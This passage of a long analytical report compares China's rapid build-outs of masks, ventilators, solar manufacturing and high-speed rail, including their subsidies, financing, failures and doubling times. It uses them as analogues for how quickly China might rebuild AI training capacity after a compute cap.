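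After leaving a compute cap, China would still have its engineers, and the state would replace the foreign customers. Foreign machines would be harder to replace, and solar provides no example of Chinese firms growing at 76% a year without access to them.

### A home market, from 2009

The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 led several European governments to cut their solar subsidies, and Chinese manufacturers lost much of their market. The central government responded by creating demand at home. Its Golden Sun program, launched in 2009, paid up to half the investment cost of grid-connected solar projects and up to 70% for off-grid ones. In 2011, the government added a national feed-in tariff about as generous as the European ones.

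Nahm finds that central support led to real growth in domestic sales only from 2012, three years after the first program. By his figures, buyers in China installed 4% of the country's solar output in 2010 and 15% in 2013. Manufacturers exported 55% of the 2013 output, which leaves 30% unaccounted for. At least one of the 2013 shares is probably too low, because manufacturers are unlikely to have stored almost a third of a year's output, even with the overproduction Nahm mentions.

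Factories kept expanding during those years anyway. In 2010 Beijing put solar on its list of strategic emerging industries, signaling to state-owned banks and local officials that they could safely keep lending. Local governments or state firms often guaranteed the loans. A new production line raised a city's growth and employment figures even if the world already had too many panels. Between 2011 and 2022 China invested more than $50 billion in solar manufacturing capacity, ten times as much as Europe. The machines used to expand mask production in February 2020 cost about a thousandth of China's solar investment.

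The United States brought a trade complaint in 2011, and the European Union brought one in 2012. Many Chinese firms then merged or closed. Suntech and LDK both went bankrupt despite support from their cities, but China's total solar output continued to grow.

### Subsidy cuts and a second boom

From 2015 the central government tried to make the industry less dependent on its support. The NDRC announced that it would begin lowering the feed-in tariff that December, and it kept cutting the rate each year as panels got cheaper. The Top Runner program, which also began in 2015, rewarded projects that used the most efficient panels and pushed older designs out of production. China still met its 2020 installation target three years early, and Beijing then moved new projects to competitive bidding.

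In 2020 Xi Jinping pledged that China's carbon emissions would peak before 2030 and fall to net zero by 2060. *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces much of the present overcapacity to that pledge. Local governments responded by again offering solar firms land, tax breaks and finance, and investors built many near-identical plants.

Home demand did grow this time. China installed 217 GW in 2023, about as much as the rest of the world combined, and 317 GW in 2025 by the official count. IEA-PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) estimates 415 GW for 2025, or about 60% of the world total. Most of the gap is probably because the official figure measures the alternating current a plant can deliver, which is normally less than the rated power of its panels. On the higher estimate, China now installs panels equal to about two thirds of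 its own module output, and some of those panels could one day power data centers. The market may have peaked, though. PV Tech's *China to add 180-240GW of new solar PV capacity in 2026* reports an expected drop of at least 24%.

### What city subsidies achieved

The best evidence on whether any of this support worked comes from a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues. They read about 2,000 Chinese policy documents on solar power and picked out those that specified an amount of money. This left 78 city-level subsidies, which 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted by 2020. Most (61) paid for installing panels, 27 supported production, and 12 of those 27 also rewarded innovation, for instance with a cash award for opening a research center. The researchers then matched the subsidies with data on 1,718 solar manufacturers' patents, revenue,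 capacity and exports.

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimated the effect of city subsidies using a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. For each group of cities that introduced a subsidy in the same year, they built a weighted mix of cities that never had one, choosing the weights so that the mix had followed the same trend before the subsidy. The estimated effect is how far the subsidizing cities then diverged from the mix. A simple before-and-after comparison would have confused the effect of the subsidies with the solar boom happening everywhere. A comparison with all other cities could also have been biased, because cities with promising solar firms may have been more likely to offer subsidies.

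Cities with any kind of subsidy ended up with 64% more patents and 21% more solar firms than their comparison cities. The effects grew over time and lasted at least 13 years. The table breaks them down by type of subsidy. A value of 2 means a city had twice as much as it would have had without the subsidy.

| Outcome and period | Installation subsidy | Production subsidy | Production plus innovation subsidy |
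|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, 2004–2020 | 1.3 (not significant) | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Solar firms, 2004–2020 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Revenue, 2004–2020 | 1.1 (not significant) | 5.9 | 12 |
| Panel capacity, 2004–2013 | 1.8 (not significant) | 12 | 19 |

These multiples are approximate conversions from the roughly logarithmic scale that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues used, and the large ones deserve little trust. Many cities had no solar industry in the early years, and on that scale the step from nothing to one small factory can look enormous. The estimates for exports are larger still, and converting them gives absurd numbers. The ranking is more reliable, because it is the same for every outcome and for direct measures of productivity. Patents weighted by later citations rose by a similar amount, so cities were not just paying for worthless filings.

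Installation subsidies reduced local air pollution but did little for local manufacturers, presumably because a city that subsidizes installation can't make its residents buy locally made panels. Production subsidies raised both output and patenting. Many of the extra patents covered improvements to the manufacturing process, which suggests that firms learned by making more panels.

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues tested whether subsidized cities grew only by drawing firms away from their neighbors, which would have added nothing to national output. Patents, revenue and exports also rose in cities next to one that introduced a subsidy. The estimate for panel capacity was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for spillovers is stronger for knowledge than for factories.

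### From cities to the whole country

To estimate the national total from the city-level effects, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built an economic model in which firms in every city decide whether to enter the industry, how much to make and whether to innovate. They set it up with data from 2004 to 2006, before the first subsidy, and then worked out how large the subsidies must have been to produce the effects they had measured: 16% of production costs, 12% of the cost of innovating and 8% of the cost of solar power. They then reran the model without the subsidies.

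In the simulation without city subsidies, the number of innovating firms and the industry's revenue still each rose by about 270% between 2006 and 2020, because demand for energy grew in China and abroad. City subsidies accounted for 45% of innovation, 38% of revenue and half of the fall in prices. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues summarize this as 40 to 50% of the aggregate change. The first two figures seem to be shares of the 2020 level. As shares of growth since 2006, they would be about 53% and 46%, so the range is roughly right either way.

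In the model, prices fall by half with subsidies and by a quarter without them, a difference of 25 percentage points. That is only a little over a quarter of the actual decline in panel prices, which fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, though the two are not strictly comparable because the model's price covers other components as well as panels.

The finding that benefits exceeded subsidy costs by 65% also depends on what counts as a benefit. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues took the extra revenue of solar manufacturers, subtracted the revenue that coal suppliers lost, and got $1.65 for each dollar of subsidy. They count revenue because firms spend most of it in China, on wages, machines and materials. But many of those workers and machines would otherwise have produced something else, so the net gain to China was probably smaller. Adding the avoided climate damage raises the figure to $3.24.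 According to the model, a budget of the same size weighted heavily toward innovation would have returned $5.24. That estimate relies on the model more than the others do, because no city offered an innovation subsidy on its own.

The study has limits that matter for a rebuild. It compares cities with each other, so it can't measure the effects of anything that reached all of them, such as Beijing's five-year plans, state bank lending or German demand. It covers only support that a city wrote into a public regulation. If some comparison cities supported their firms without such a regulation, the true effects were larger than the estimates. For the earliest subsidies, it has only three years of prior data to establish a trend. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues could not reliably tell when a subsidy ended, and they caution that older industries with less left to learn may respond less.

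The study also does not estimate how much sooner China reached any given level of capacity because of the subsidies. Its capacity data end in 2013 and its other data by 2020, before the worst of the recent losses. It does not establish what happened abroad, where a preliminary paper by Gentile and colleagues finds that competition from China reduced solar innovation.

### Who built the industry

Nahm argues that local governments and private firms started China's solar industry with almost no guidance from Beijing, and that the central government then spent years dealing with the results. This contradicts many accounts, which credit central planning for the industry's success. The IEA gives more credit than Nahm does to national policy, which treated solar as a strategic sector and expanded demand at home.

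Nahm is convincing on the period before 2009. The national plan for 2001 to 2005 included solar as a target but offered little more than encouragement, and Beijing did nothing to create a home market. His argument is harder to sustain for the years after 2009. Many more firms would probably have failed without the central government's rescue, and they could hardly have borrowed so much from state banks if Beijing had objected. The Communist Party also controlled the promotion system for the officials who competed for factories. Although Beijing did not design the industry, it set the incentives and, once the industry existed, paid for much of its expansion.

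Competition among cities sped up the build-out mainly because officials did not wait for demand. A mayor could take credit for a factory as soon as it opened, and if he turned it down, another city would probably take it. In the model, spreading the same budget evenly over all 358 cities would have benefited consumers about as much as the way cities actually spent it, so local officials do not seem to have been especially good at choosing where to invest. But that simulation holds total spending fixed, and the main effect of competition was probably to increase how much cities spent.

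The OECD found that solar was the most heavily subsidized of 15 sectors between 2005 and 2024, with support worth 3.2% of firms' revenue, compared with an average of 0.9%. (Chinese chip firms received support worth nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022.) The 3.2% is far below the 16% production subsidy in the model, but it is an average across firms in all countries and over many years, while the 16% applies only to cities that subsidized production.

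### Too many panels

Building ahead of demand left China with far more factories than it could use. World capacity for making modules reached 1,315 GW in 2025, according to Enerdata, an energy research firm, while manufacturers shipped 643 GW. Most of that capacity is in China. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024, CSIS reports, and polysilicon prices fell by more than 80% over the same two years. By 2024 several Chinese firms were selling modules for less than they cost to make.

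The Economist (2025) reported that more than 40 Chinese solar companies had gone bankrupt, delisted or been sold since 2024, and that the five largest had laid off a third of their workers. Companies in OECD countries made 80% of the world's panels in 2005 but less than 10% in 2023, partly because Chinese firms with state support could survive low prices for longer than they could.

Beijing is now trying to undo some of the expansion. TaiyangNews' *China's Solar PV Manufacturing Faces Demand, Pricing Reset In 2025* describes a government-led campaign against price wars. In December 2025, regulators introduced a fund to buy out and close nearly a third of the less efficient polysilicon capacity, according to Power Peak Digest. On April 1, 2026, the government ended the tax rebate on solar exports, which had helped manufacturers sell cheaply abroad. CPIA expects mandatory quality standards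 to follow.

Output has started to fall, most clearly in the early stages of the supply chain. GreentechLead's *China Solar PV Market Hits Record 317 GW in 2025* reports that polysilicon production fell by 27% in 2025 and wafer production by 12%, with smaller declines for cells and modules. The cell and module figures are less certain, because PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon production has recorded its first decline in 12 years* reports that module output rose by 13.5% in the first ten months of the year. Both reports could be right only if factories had almost doubled their monthly output at the end of 2024, so the two series probably cover different sets of firms.

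The campaign has not yet restored profits. Daqo, a polysilicon maker, reduced its losses in 2025, but TCL Solar still expected to lose at least 3.6 billion yuan ($500 million) in the first half of 2026. Closing these plants is much slower than building them was, because the local governments that competed to open them now have jobs and tax revenue to protect.

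## High-speed rail since 2004

China's central government planned the high-speed railways and built them through companies it owned, whereas it left the early solar industry largely to mayors and private founders. Of the three build-outs, rail is therefore the closest to a rebuild of AI training capacity that the state would direct from start to finish. China built track, bridges and stations faster than any other country has. It took longer to develop its own trains, and the first ones it used were Japanese and European designs.

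### A 12,000 km plan and 50,400 km of track

China tested high-speed technology before committing to a network. It opened a 30 km magnetic-levitation line in Shanghai in 2002, found the technology too expensive and incompatible with the existing railway, and settled on ordinary steel rails built to a higher standard. Two test lines totalling more than 500 km followed in 2003 and 2006, according to the World Bank study *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019).

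In 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a long-term railway plan that included 12,000 km of high-speed line by 2020, in four north–south and four east–west corridors. The aim was mainly to relieve congestion. Freight was growing by 7.5% a year, and moving long-distance passengers to new tracks would free the old ones for freight. The government raised the target to 16,000 km in 2008. The first 350 km/h line opened that August between Beijing and Tianjin, and by the end of 2012 passengers could travel on new track from Beijing to Shanghai (1,318 km) and to Guangzhou (2,105 km). A second revision in 2016 raised the 2020 target to 30,000 km and added goals of 38,000 km for 2025 and 45,000 km for 2030.

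China's high-speed network had passed 10,000 km by the end of 2013, according to the World Bank's *Cost of High Speed Rail in China One Third Lower* (2014). By the end of 2017 it had reached 25,162 km, about two thirds of the world's high-speed lines. Xinhua's *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026) gives 37,900 km for the end of 2020, within 100 km of the target for 2025. The network passed its 2030 target six years early, with 48,000 km at the end of 2024, according to the national operator's figure reported by Shenzhen Government Online. By the end of 2025 it had 50,400 km.

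The NDRC plans to add about 10,000 km between 2026 and 2030, according to Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology, expand network in 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The lengths above imply the following construction rates.

| Period | High-speed line added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | About 15,000 km | 3,800 km |
| 2018–2020 | 12,700 km | 4,200 km |
| 2021–2025 | 12,500 km | 2,500 km |
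| 2026–2030 (planned) | About 10,000 km | 2,000 km |

The first row is probably slightly too high, because the World Bank's figure for 2013 seems to exclude lines slower than 250 km/h, while the later figures include lines from 200 km/h. The network took four years to grow from 40,000 to 50,000 km, which was slower than its earlier growth, though China Daily's *High-speed rail mirror of China's modernisation* calls it remarkable. Four more sections opened in September 2026, and Xinhua's *China railway passenger trips hit record high in first three quarters* (2026) forecasts that the network will reach 70,000 km by 2035.

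Lawrence and colleagues attribute much of the speed to stable planning. They write that the government's long-term plan "cannot be subsequently modified" once released, but they also describe two revisions that raised the 2020 target from 12,000 to 30,000 km. The remark makes more sense as a promise not to cut the plan. A contractor who had bought a bridge-laying machine because of the 2004 plan could only gain when the government added lines. The five-year plans that listed individual projects rarely changed, so firms knew what work was coming and could hire and invest for it.

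### How a line gets planned and paid for

Until 2013 the Ministry of Railways ran the trains and regulated them. Beijing then split it into a regulator and an operating company, now called China State Railway Group, which belongs to the Ministry of Finance. Most of the firms that build the lines are part of central state-owned enterprises under SASAC, which also oversees CRRC, the company that makes the trains. Lawrence and colleagues consider this central control a key reason the network grew so fast.

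For each line, the national railway and the provinces along the route set up a joint venture. The owners typically put in half the money as equity, and the venture borrows the rest, mostly from Chinese lenders such as the China Development Bank. A province often contributes land in exchange for its shares. Because the government that has to clear the land also owns part of the line, it has an interest in avoiding the delays in buying land and moving residents that can hold up a railway for years in many countries.

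Local governments also expected to profit from the stations. Cities often had them built on empty land outside town and then sold the surrounding plots to developers. Lawrence and colleagues cite a count of at least 139 cities with a "new town" around a station. Some became lively districts, but many failed because they were too far from the existing city or had too many apartments.

The NDRC approves a project based on a feasibility study, and construction usually starts less than a year after work on that study begins. The joint venture has to invite competing bids. But most of the contractors belong to two central state-owned groups, China Railway Construction Corporation and China Railway Group, which also control seven of China's eight railway design institutes. Much of the competition is therefore between sister companies.

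Management follows a standard pattern too. The ministry introduced it in 2007 with the slogan "everything has a standard, everything has a process, everything has a responsible person". The joint venture's project managers can make decisions without constantly consulting Beijing, and they usually stay until the line is finished, so they can't leave problems to a successor. Contractors tie their own managers' pay to results. At one construction company, the bonus ranges from nothing to 150% of base salary, depending on quarterly scores for safety, quality, financial reporting, punctuality and relations with outsiders. The project team often gets a share of the profit as well, which gives it a reason to save money, while the other scores presumably discourage it from cutting spending too far.

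### Standard beams and cheap kilometers

Every line with the same top speed follows the same technical code. At 350 km/h, for example, the two tracks lie five meters apart and curves normally have a radius of at least seven kilometers. Engineers still have to adapt a route to its terrain, but they don't have to design each bridge from scratch.

The viaduct is the best example of reusing one design. Chinese planners often put track on viaducts even across flat land, because this takes less farmland and displaces fewer people. Workers cast the concrete beams in advance to a standard design, and special vehicles carry them along the line and set them on the piers. When one project ends, the crew and its beam-casting equipment move to the next. In 2014 a double-track viaduct cost 57 to 73 million yuan per kilometer. Data center builders can also repeat one design many times, although a data center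 needs far more specialized equipment inside.

High-speed lines in China cost about two thirds as much as those in other countries. Lawrence and colleagues looked at 60 Chinese projects and found average costs of $20.6 million per kilometer for 350 km/h lines and $16.9 million for 250 km/h lines. Costs for projects with the same top speed could differ by a factor of two, depending on terrain, land costs and what the project included. Their estimates of the saving relative to Europe range from about 30% to at least 40%, but they had data on only ten European lines. The World Bank put the European cost in 2014 at $25 million to $39 million per kilometer, and the estimate for California at up to $56 million.

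Lower wages explain part of the difference. In 2014 Gerald Ollivier, a World Bank transport specialist, called the size of the program "one possible reason" for the rest, since a large program makes standard designs worthwhile and lets firms spread the cost of a machine over many projects. Lawrence and colleagues more confidently call standardization a key factor. They are probably right, but both the wages and the program were unusual, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Chinese trains are cheaper too, costing a third to a half as much as foreign ones.

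### Trains from Japan and Europe

In 2004 China could do the concrete work for high-speed rail without foreign help, but it couldn't build a reliable high-speed train. The railway ministry invited bids that year for trains able to run at 200 km/h. Foreign makers could take part only with a Chinese partner, and they had to agree to hand over designs and teach the partner to build the trains. Alstom of France, Bombardier of Canada and a Japanese group led by Kawasaki won orders. Siemens of Germany asked for more than the ministry would pay and won no order, but a year later it accepted a similar deal for faster trains.

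The Kawasaki and Alstom contracts show how the technology transfer worked. Each covered 60 trains. The foreign maker delivered three complete trains and six more as kits for its Chinese partner to assemble. The partner then built the remaining 51 with a growing share of local parts. The ministry got these terms largely because it was the only buyer in what would clearly become the world's biggest market, so any maker that refused had to expect a rival to accept.

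Chinese factories quickly learned to build foreign designs. The new trains entered regular service in April 2007 on upgraded older lines, and Siemens-designed trains ran on the Beijing–Tianjin line when it opened the following year. Replacing the foreign designs took longer. In 2008 the railway and science ministries agreed on a joint program to develop a Chinese train, involving 25 universities, 11 research institutes, 51 national laboratories and engineering centers, and more than 10,000 engineers and technicians. By 2010 CRRC's predecessor firms had a faster model in service, which Kawasaki regarded as a modified version of its own. The Fuxing, the first family of trains that China presents as fully its own, started carrying passengers in 2017, 13 years after the first contracts.

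Xinhua's *China's high-speed rail mileage tops 50,000 km* (2025) reports that 84% of the 254 critical technical standards for the Fuxing train are Chinese and that Chinese engineers developed its overall design and core technology. The 84% figure doesn't show how many of the train's more than 40,000 components are made in China, because a train that follows Chinese standards can still use imported parts, such as bearings.

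Foreign technology also helped firms that had not received it. *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie 2021) examines innovation near the firms that took part. An earlier version, *International technology transfer and domestic innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie 2015), explains why this case is useful for research. The transfer was large and sudden, covered particular technologies, and reached firms in many cities. Its timing also arguably had little to do with how inventive those firms were at the time. This makes the transfer a more plausible cause of any later increase in nearby innovation than if Beijing had simply picked cities that were already doing well. Lin and colleagues found significant spillovers to nearby firms outside the program. Knowledge also spread from subsidized cities to their neighbors in the solar industry.

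The effect on foreign firms may have been the opposite. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that wants rich countries to shut Chinese train makers out of public contracts, estimates that non-Chinese high-speed rail firms would have doubled their American rail patents if CRRC held 15% of the world market instead of 70%. That difference in market share is far larger than any change the firms have experienced, so the exact number deserves little weight. But the foreign suppliers clearly helped create a competitor that has taken much of their market, and makers of other advanced equipment have had twenty years to learn from their experience.

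China could not strike a similar bargain after leaving a compute cap. In 2004 no government stopped Kawasaki or Siemens from selling to China, but ASML already can't sell China its most advanced machines, whatever terms Beijing offers.

### The 2008 stimulus

Local governments were already pressing for more railways when the global financial crisis began. In November 2008 Beijing announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan (almost $600 billion at the time), with more than a third planned for transport and power networks. Railway investment roughly doubled, from about 400 billion yuan in 2008 to more than 800 billion in 2010.

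The stimulus brought construction forward more than it enlarged the plan, since the 2008 revision raised the 2020 target by only a third. The ministry could spend the money quickly because it already had approved routes, test results, technical standards, and manufacturers that had just learned to build the trains. If the crisis had come in 2003, the ministry would have had to wait for designs before spending much of the money. For a government trying to rebuild something else quickly, the years of preparation before 2008 may matter more than the two years of heavy spending.

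Between 2005 and 2015, China invested about 2.5 trillion yuan ($370 billion) in its high-speed rail network, more than seven times what it invested in solar manufacturing capacity between 2011 and 2022.

### Wenzhou and the railway ministry

The hurry contributed to a fatal crash near Wenzhou on July 23, 2011. Lightning damaged signaling equipment on a coastal line that had opened less than two years earlier, and the control system then failed to show that a train had stopped on the track ahead. A second train hit it from behind on a viaduct, and several cars fell to the ground. The crash killed 40 people and injured at least 172.

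The State Council's investigation report, published that December, put the main blame on people rather than on the lightning, which officials had blamed at first. It found serious design flaws in the control equipment, which should have switched to a red signal when it failed. It also found that the ministry had approved the equipment after a careless review and that railway staff had responded badly to the failure. The investigators held 54 people responsible, including the former railway minister, Liu Zhijun.

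The Communist Party had already removed Liu in February 2011 for corruption. In 2013 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for abuse of power and for taking more than 64 million yuan ($10 million) in bribes, partly in return for help with railway contracts. Zhang Shuguang, the engineer who had led the purchases of foreign trains, received a suspended death sentence for bribery in 2014. The railway ministry had set the rules, awarded the contracts and inspected the results, and few outsiders could check its work. This concentration of power had helped it build quickly but also made bribery easy. Beijing abolished the ministry in March 2013.

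The 2011 Wenzhou crash temporarily slowed the program. The government cut top speeds, suspended approval of new lines and inspected the existing ones, and railway investment fell by almost a third that year. Trains did not return to 350 km/h until 2017. But crews finished many of the lines already under construction, and by 2014 investment was close to its earlier peak.

China has not had another high-speed crash on that scale. Lawrence and colleagues describe a cautious system for opening a line. Inspectors check the finished construction, and a test train then runs repeatedly at different speeds to see whether signals, power and brakes work together. A safety assessment comes next, and final acceptance usually follows only after a year of trial operation. Once a line is open, an empty train runs over it every morning before the first service. It is less clear how far the regional railways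 followed such procedures before 2011, but the inquiry gives reason to doubt that they did.

### Lines that cannot service their debt

Many lines earn too little to pay for themselves. Lawrence and colleagues compared 2016 traffic on 31 lines with the traffic each type of line needs in its opening year, when interest payments are highest. The table shows the annual passengers required, averaged along the line, and how many of the 31 lines could cover each cost.

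| What ticket revenue must cover, besides running the trains | Passengers needed, 200–250 km/h | Lines that manage it (of 16) | Passengers needed, 300–350 km/h | Lines that manage it (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track maintenance | 21 million | 5 | 9 million | 15 |
| Maintenance and interest | 53 million | 0 | 21 million | 9 |
| Maintenance, interest and repayment | 85 million | 0 | 33 million | 5 |

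The slower lines do badly mainly because their fares are low. The government kept fares almost unchanged from 2007 to 2016, while average urban incomes more than doubled. Passengers on slower lines paid about 0.28 yuan (4 US cents) per kilometer, compared with 0.50 yuan on fast lines. The state railway has been able to raise fares since 2016. On one coastal line, it raised second-class fares by up to 20% and apparently lost few passengers. But that line runs through a rich region, and a line between poorer inland cities could not raise fares as easily.

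When a joint venture can't pay, the railway's regional branch may maintain the track without pay, or the national operator may take over some of the interest. So the losses end up with the national railway, whose debt reached 6.2 trillion yuan (about $870 billion) in mid-2024, according to Jennings (2024) in the South China Morning Post. The debt covers the whole railway, including freight, and is about six times its 2025 transport revenue.

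The debt is not an immediate danger. Xinhua's *China Railway's transport revenue tops 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2026) puts the railway's debt at 62.5% of its assets at the end of 2025, one percentage point lower than a year before. In the first nine months of 2026 the railway made a profit of 13 billion yuan on revenue of 914 billion, according to *国铁集团：2026 年前三季度营收 9143 亿元，净利润盈利 130 亿元* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That margin of 1.4% is far too small to pay off trillions of yuan in debt. The railway keeps borrowing instead, and lenders evidently trust the state behind it. Some of the new railway bonds described in a notice in 中国证券报 (2026), a Chinese securities newspaper, run for 30 years and repay no principal until 2056.

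### Whether the network was worth it

Lawrence and colleagues estimate that the network as it stood at the end of 2015 will earn a financial return of 6% a year over 30 years of operation, roughly what the railway pays to borrow. The return is 5.5% on high-speed revenues and costs alone. Counting the money the railway saved by not having to expand its older lines raises it to 6.4%, and adding the network's value at the end of the 30 years brings it to 8.6%. Over a period ending in 2035, the return is only 4.1%.

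The average also includes a wide gap between lines designed for 300 to 350 km/h, which return 9.7%, and slower lines, which return 0.2%. Lower fares on the slower lines account for more than half of the difference, and thinner traffic accounts for the rest.

The economic return, which counts benefits to society as well as to the railway, is 8%. Most of the benefit comes from the time passengers save, valued according to their wages. Lawrence and colleagues add 20% to the total for regional development, based on studies in other countries, and without this the return falls to 6.8%. If the time savings were worth half as much, it would fall to 5.8%. The 8% is net of inflation and the 6% is not, so the real gap between them is more than two percentage points. The World Bank's *China's Experience with High Speed Rail Offers Lessons for Other Countries* (2019), a press release for the study, describes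 the 8% as well above what China could expect to earn on other large investments of this kind.

Critics doubt that most of the network will ever do so well. Zhao Jian, an economist at Beijing Jiaotong University, has long argued that only a few trunk lines have enough passengers and that total ticket revenue hardly covers the interest on the construction loans. He also objects that high-speed lines carry almost no freight, so ordinary railways would have done more for the economy. But moving passengers to the new lines was meant to make room for freight on the old ones, which weakens this objection. In 2016 Atif Ansar, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues at Oxford examined 95 large road and rail projects in China and concluded that more than half had cost more than they were worth. But most of the projects were roads, and few if any were high-speed lines.

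The World Bank's figures support Zhao on the lines built since. The 8% return depends on traffic, which averaged 23 million passengers a year in 2015. At 15 million the return would be about 5%, and at 7 million it would be zero. China mostly built the busiest corridors first. Just over half of today's network has opened since the end of 2017, much of it to smaller cities. Unless those lines are much busier than would be expected from their locations, the return on the whole network is probably below 8%. The World Bank also had a stake in the result because it helped finance some 2,600 km of the lines, and its study builds on a report by a design institute that belongs to the national railway.

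## Comparing the three build-outs on one scale

The length of a high-speed rail network counts all the track laid so far, whereas mask output is what factories make in a day, so comparing their growth can mislead even when both figures are right. Energy researchers argued over the same problem in 2016, after Benjamin Sovacool collected ten cases in which a new fuel or device had spread quickly. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied that the cases looked fast partly because of how he had measured them. For example, he counted a transition as complete when the new technology reached 25% of its market, while earlier studies used 50%, and this alone halved the measured times. *The history and politics of energy transitions*, a working paper that reviews the dispute, considers each side partly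 right.

### Four rules of measurement

The timing of each build-out should start with the government's decision to build, because a rebuild after a compute cap would start there too. Dating high-speed rail from the first 350 km/h service in 2008 would leave out the four years of work that followed the 2004 plan.

Preparation before the decision to build should be counted separately. Grubler and colleagues cite a study in which 16 energy technologies took an average of 22 years to get from first commercial use to 2.5% of their potential users. Countries that adopt a technology later skip much of this period. Japan opened its first high-speed line in 1964, so Chinese engineers could draw on 40 years of foreign experience that doesn't show up in China's construction rate.

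The baseline should be the industry's output in a normal period, and the final figure should include only usable output. Both rules matter most for masks, because the count began during a holiday and many of the masks were of poor quality.

Even with these rules, the units differ, because some figures measure a flow, such as new cars each year, and others measure a stock, such as all the cars on the road, which changes more slowly. Within a year of a new American regulation, every new car had a catalytic converter, but converters took ten years to reach 80% of the cars on the road. China's rail network is also a stock. Between 2013 and 2017 it grew at a rate that would double it every three years. The next doubling took eight years, although China was still adding about 3,200 km a year, compared with 3,800 km before. For rail, the yearly addition is therefore more informative than a doubling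 time. A training cluster is a stock of chips, so a rebuild depends on how many chips the fabs have delivered in total as well as on how fast their output is growing.

### Three doubling times for masks

The doubling time is the length of the period divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. Official mask output grew twelvefold in the 28 days from February 1 to February 29, 2020, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 7.8 days. But the count began at the holiday low of about 10 million a day. Measured from the normal 20 million, output grew 5.8-fold, which is 2.5 doublings at about 11 days each. About one of the 3.6 doublings was therefore a return to normal output. That recovery was quick. Plants had reopened 73% of mask capacity by February 7, according to Xinhua's *China's mask production recovering as work resumption quickens* (2020).

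The 20 million figure is a measure of capacity. *Flow of masks links united global fight against COVID-19* (Zhao, 2020) reports that China made just over 5 billion masks in 2019, or about 14 million per calendar day. From that level, output doubled every nine days, while comparing capacity with capacity gives a doubling time of 12 days. The starting date makes a bigger difference. If the decision to expand came with the Wuhan lockdown on January 23, the rise from 20 million to 116 million took 37 days, a doubling time of about 15 days.

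N95 mask output had a doubling time of about 18 days, based on growth from 600,000 a day on February 2 to 1.66 million on February 29. Other official figures for early February are far lower and would give seven to ten days. Zhao lists 600,000 as the daily capacity for medical N95s in 2019, so the ministry official who gave that number as output may have been quoting capacity. If so, the 18-day figure starts from a normal level, while the faster ones start from the holiday low. After February, growth slowed to a doubling time of about 45 days, with N95 capacity rising from 1.96 million a day in China Daily's report to 3.4 million on April 5.

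China's exports of ordinary masks kept rising into May. It exported 3.9 billion masks between March 1 and April 4, or about 110 million a day. The total reached 27.8 billion by the end of April, according to customs figures published by the State Council of China. Exports therefore averaged about 920 million a day for the rest of that month. The white paper's total of 70.6 billion by the end of May implies 1.4 billion a day in May. That is about 70 times normal capacity, reached some 16 weeks after the lockdown, which is equivalent to doubling about every 19 days. Nobody has published a count of how many of the masks were usable.

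None of these rates is a good guide to growth over a longer period. If mask output had kept doubling every 11 days, it would have grown about ten-billion-fold in a year.

### The comparison

An empty cell in the table means no reliable figure or description exists. Solar has no decision date because founders, mayors and Beijing committed to it at different times.

| | Decision to first output | Doubling time or yearly addition | Earlier base | Imported inputs | Cost of failure |
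|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masks | 12 days for a new filter-fabric line | 11 days (February 2020) | Capacity for 20 million a day, and many factories that could convert | Few, apart from finished masks in the worst weeks | Poor protection, returned goods |
| N95 masks | | 18 days (February 2020) | Capacity for 600,000 a day | | Infected medical staff |
| Invasive ventilators | | | 21 makers, eight of them certified for Europe | Valves, turbines and other core parts | Death of a patient |
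| Solar modules | | 15 months (2004–2013), about 2.7 years (2013–2025) | Almost none | Production machines, at first | Less electricity, bankrupt firms |
| High-speed rail | About four years | 2,500 to 4,200 km a year since 2014 | Ordinary railways and test lines | Train designs and components | Fatal crashes |

The ventilator row has no growth rate because the only reliable capacity figure hardly changed. The industry ministry put capacity at 2,200 invasive machines a week at the end of March and repeated that number on April 8, according to Caixin. Some expansion was possible, since Mindray reported tripling capacity at its Shenzhen plant to about 3,000 ventilators a month, partly by nearly doubling the workforce. But Mindray's figure doesn't separate invasive machines from simpler ones.

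Chinese factories made about 27 GW of solar modules in 2013, according to the industry association CPIA, and 620 GW in 2025, so output doubled every 2.7 years on average. Comparing 2025 output with the industry's 2013 capacity would give a doubling time of almost four years, but much of that capacity was idle.

*Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) fits growth curves to 11 unusually fast build-outs, including American aircraft in the Second World War, French nuclear power and Chinese high-speed rail. Early growth averaged 126% a year, enough to double output about every ten months. A few wartime cases raise that average, and only American war production grew by more than 100% a year. Wind and solar power averaged 39% worldwide in their fastest years. China's solar firms, which grew 76% a year before 2013, were thus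 fast even by emergency standards, although high percentages are easier to reach from a very small start. The 126% average excludes Covid vaccinations as an outlier, and ordinary masks should probably be excluded too.

### How far to trust official output figures

Chinese officials often have a reason to report high numbers. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Wei Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues used tax records to re-estimate the country's output and concluded that official figures overstated growth by almost two percentage points a year after 2008. In their account, local governments, which Beijing rewards for growth, had inflated their industrial output, and the national statistics office had corrected too little of the excess. But in 2017, Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared official figures with satellite images of lights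 at night and found that growth might even be higher than reported.

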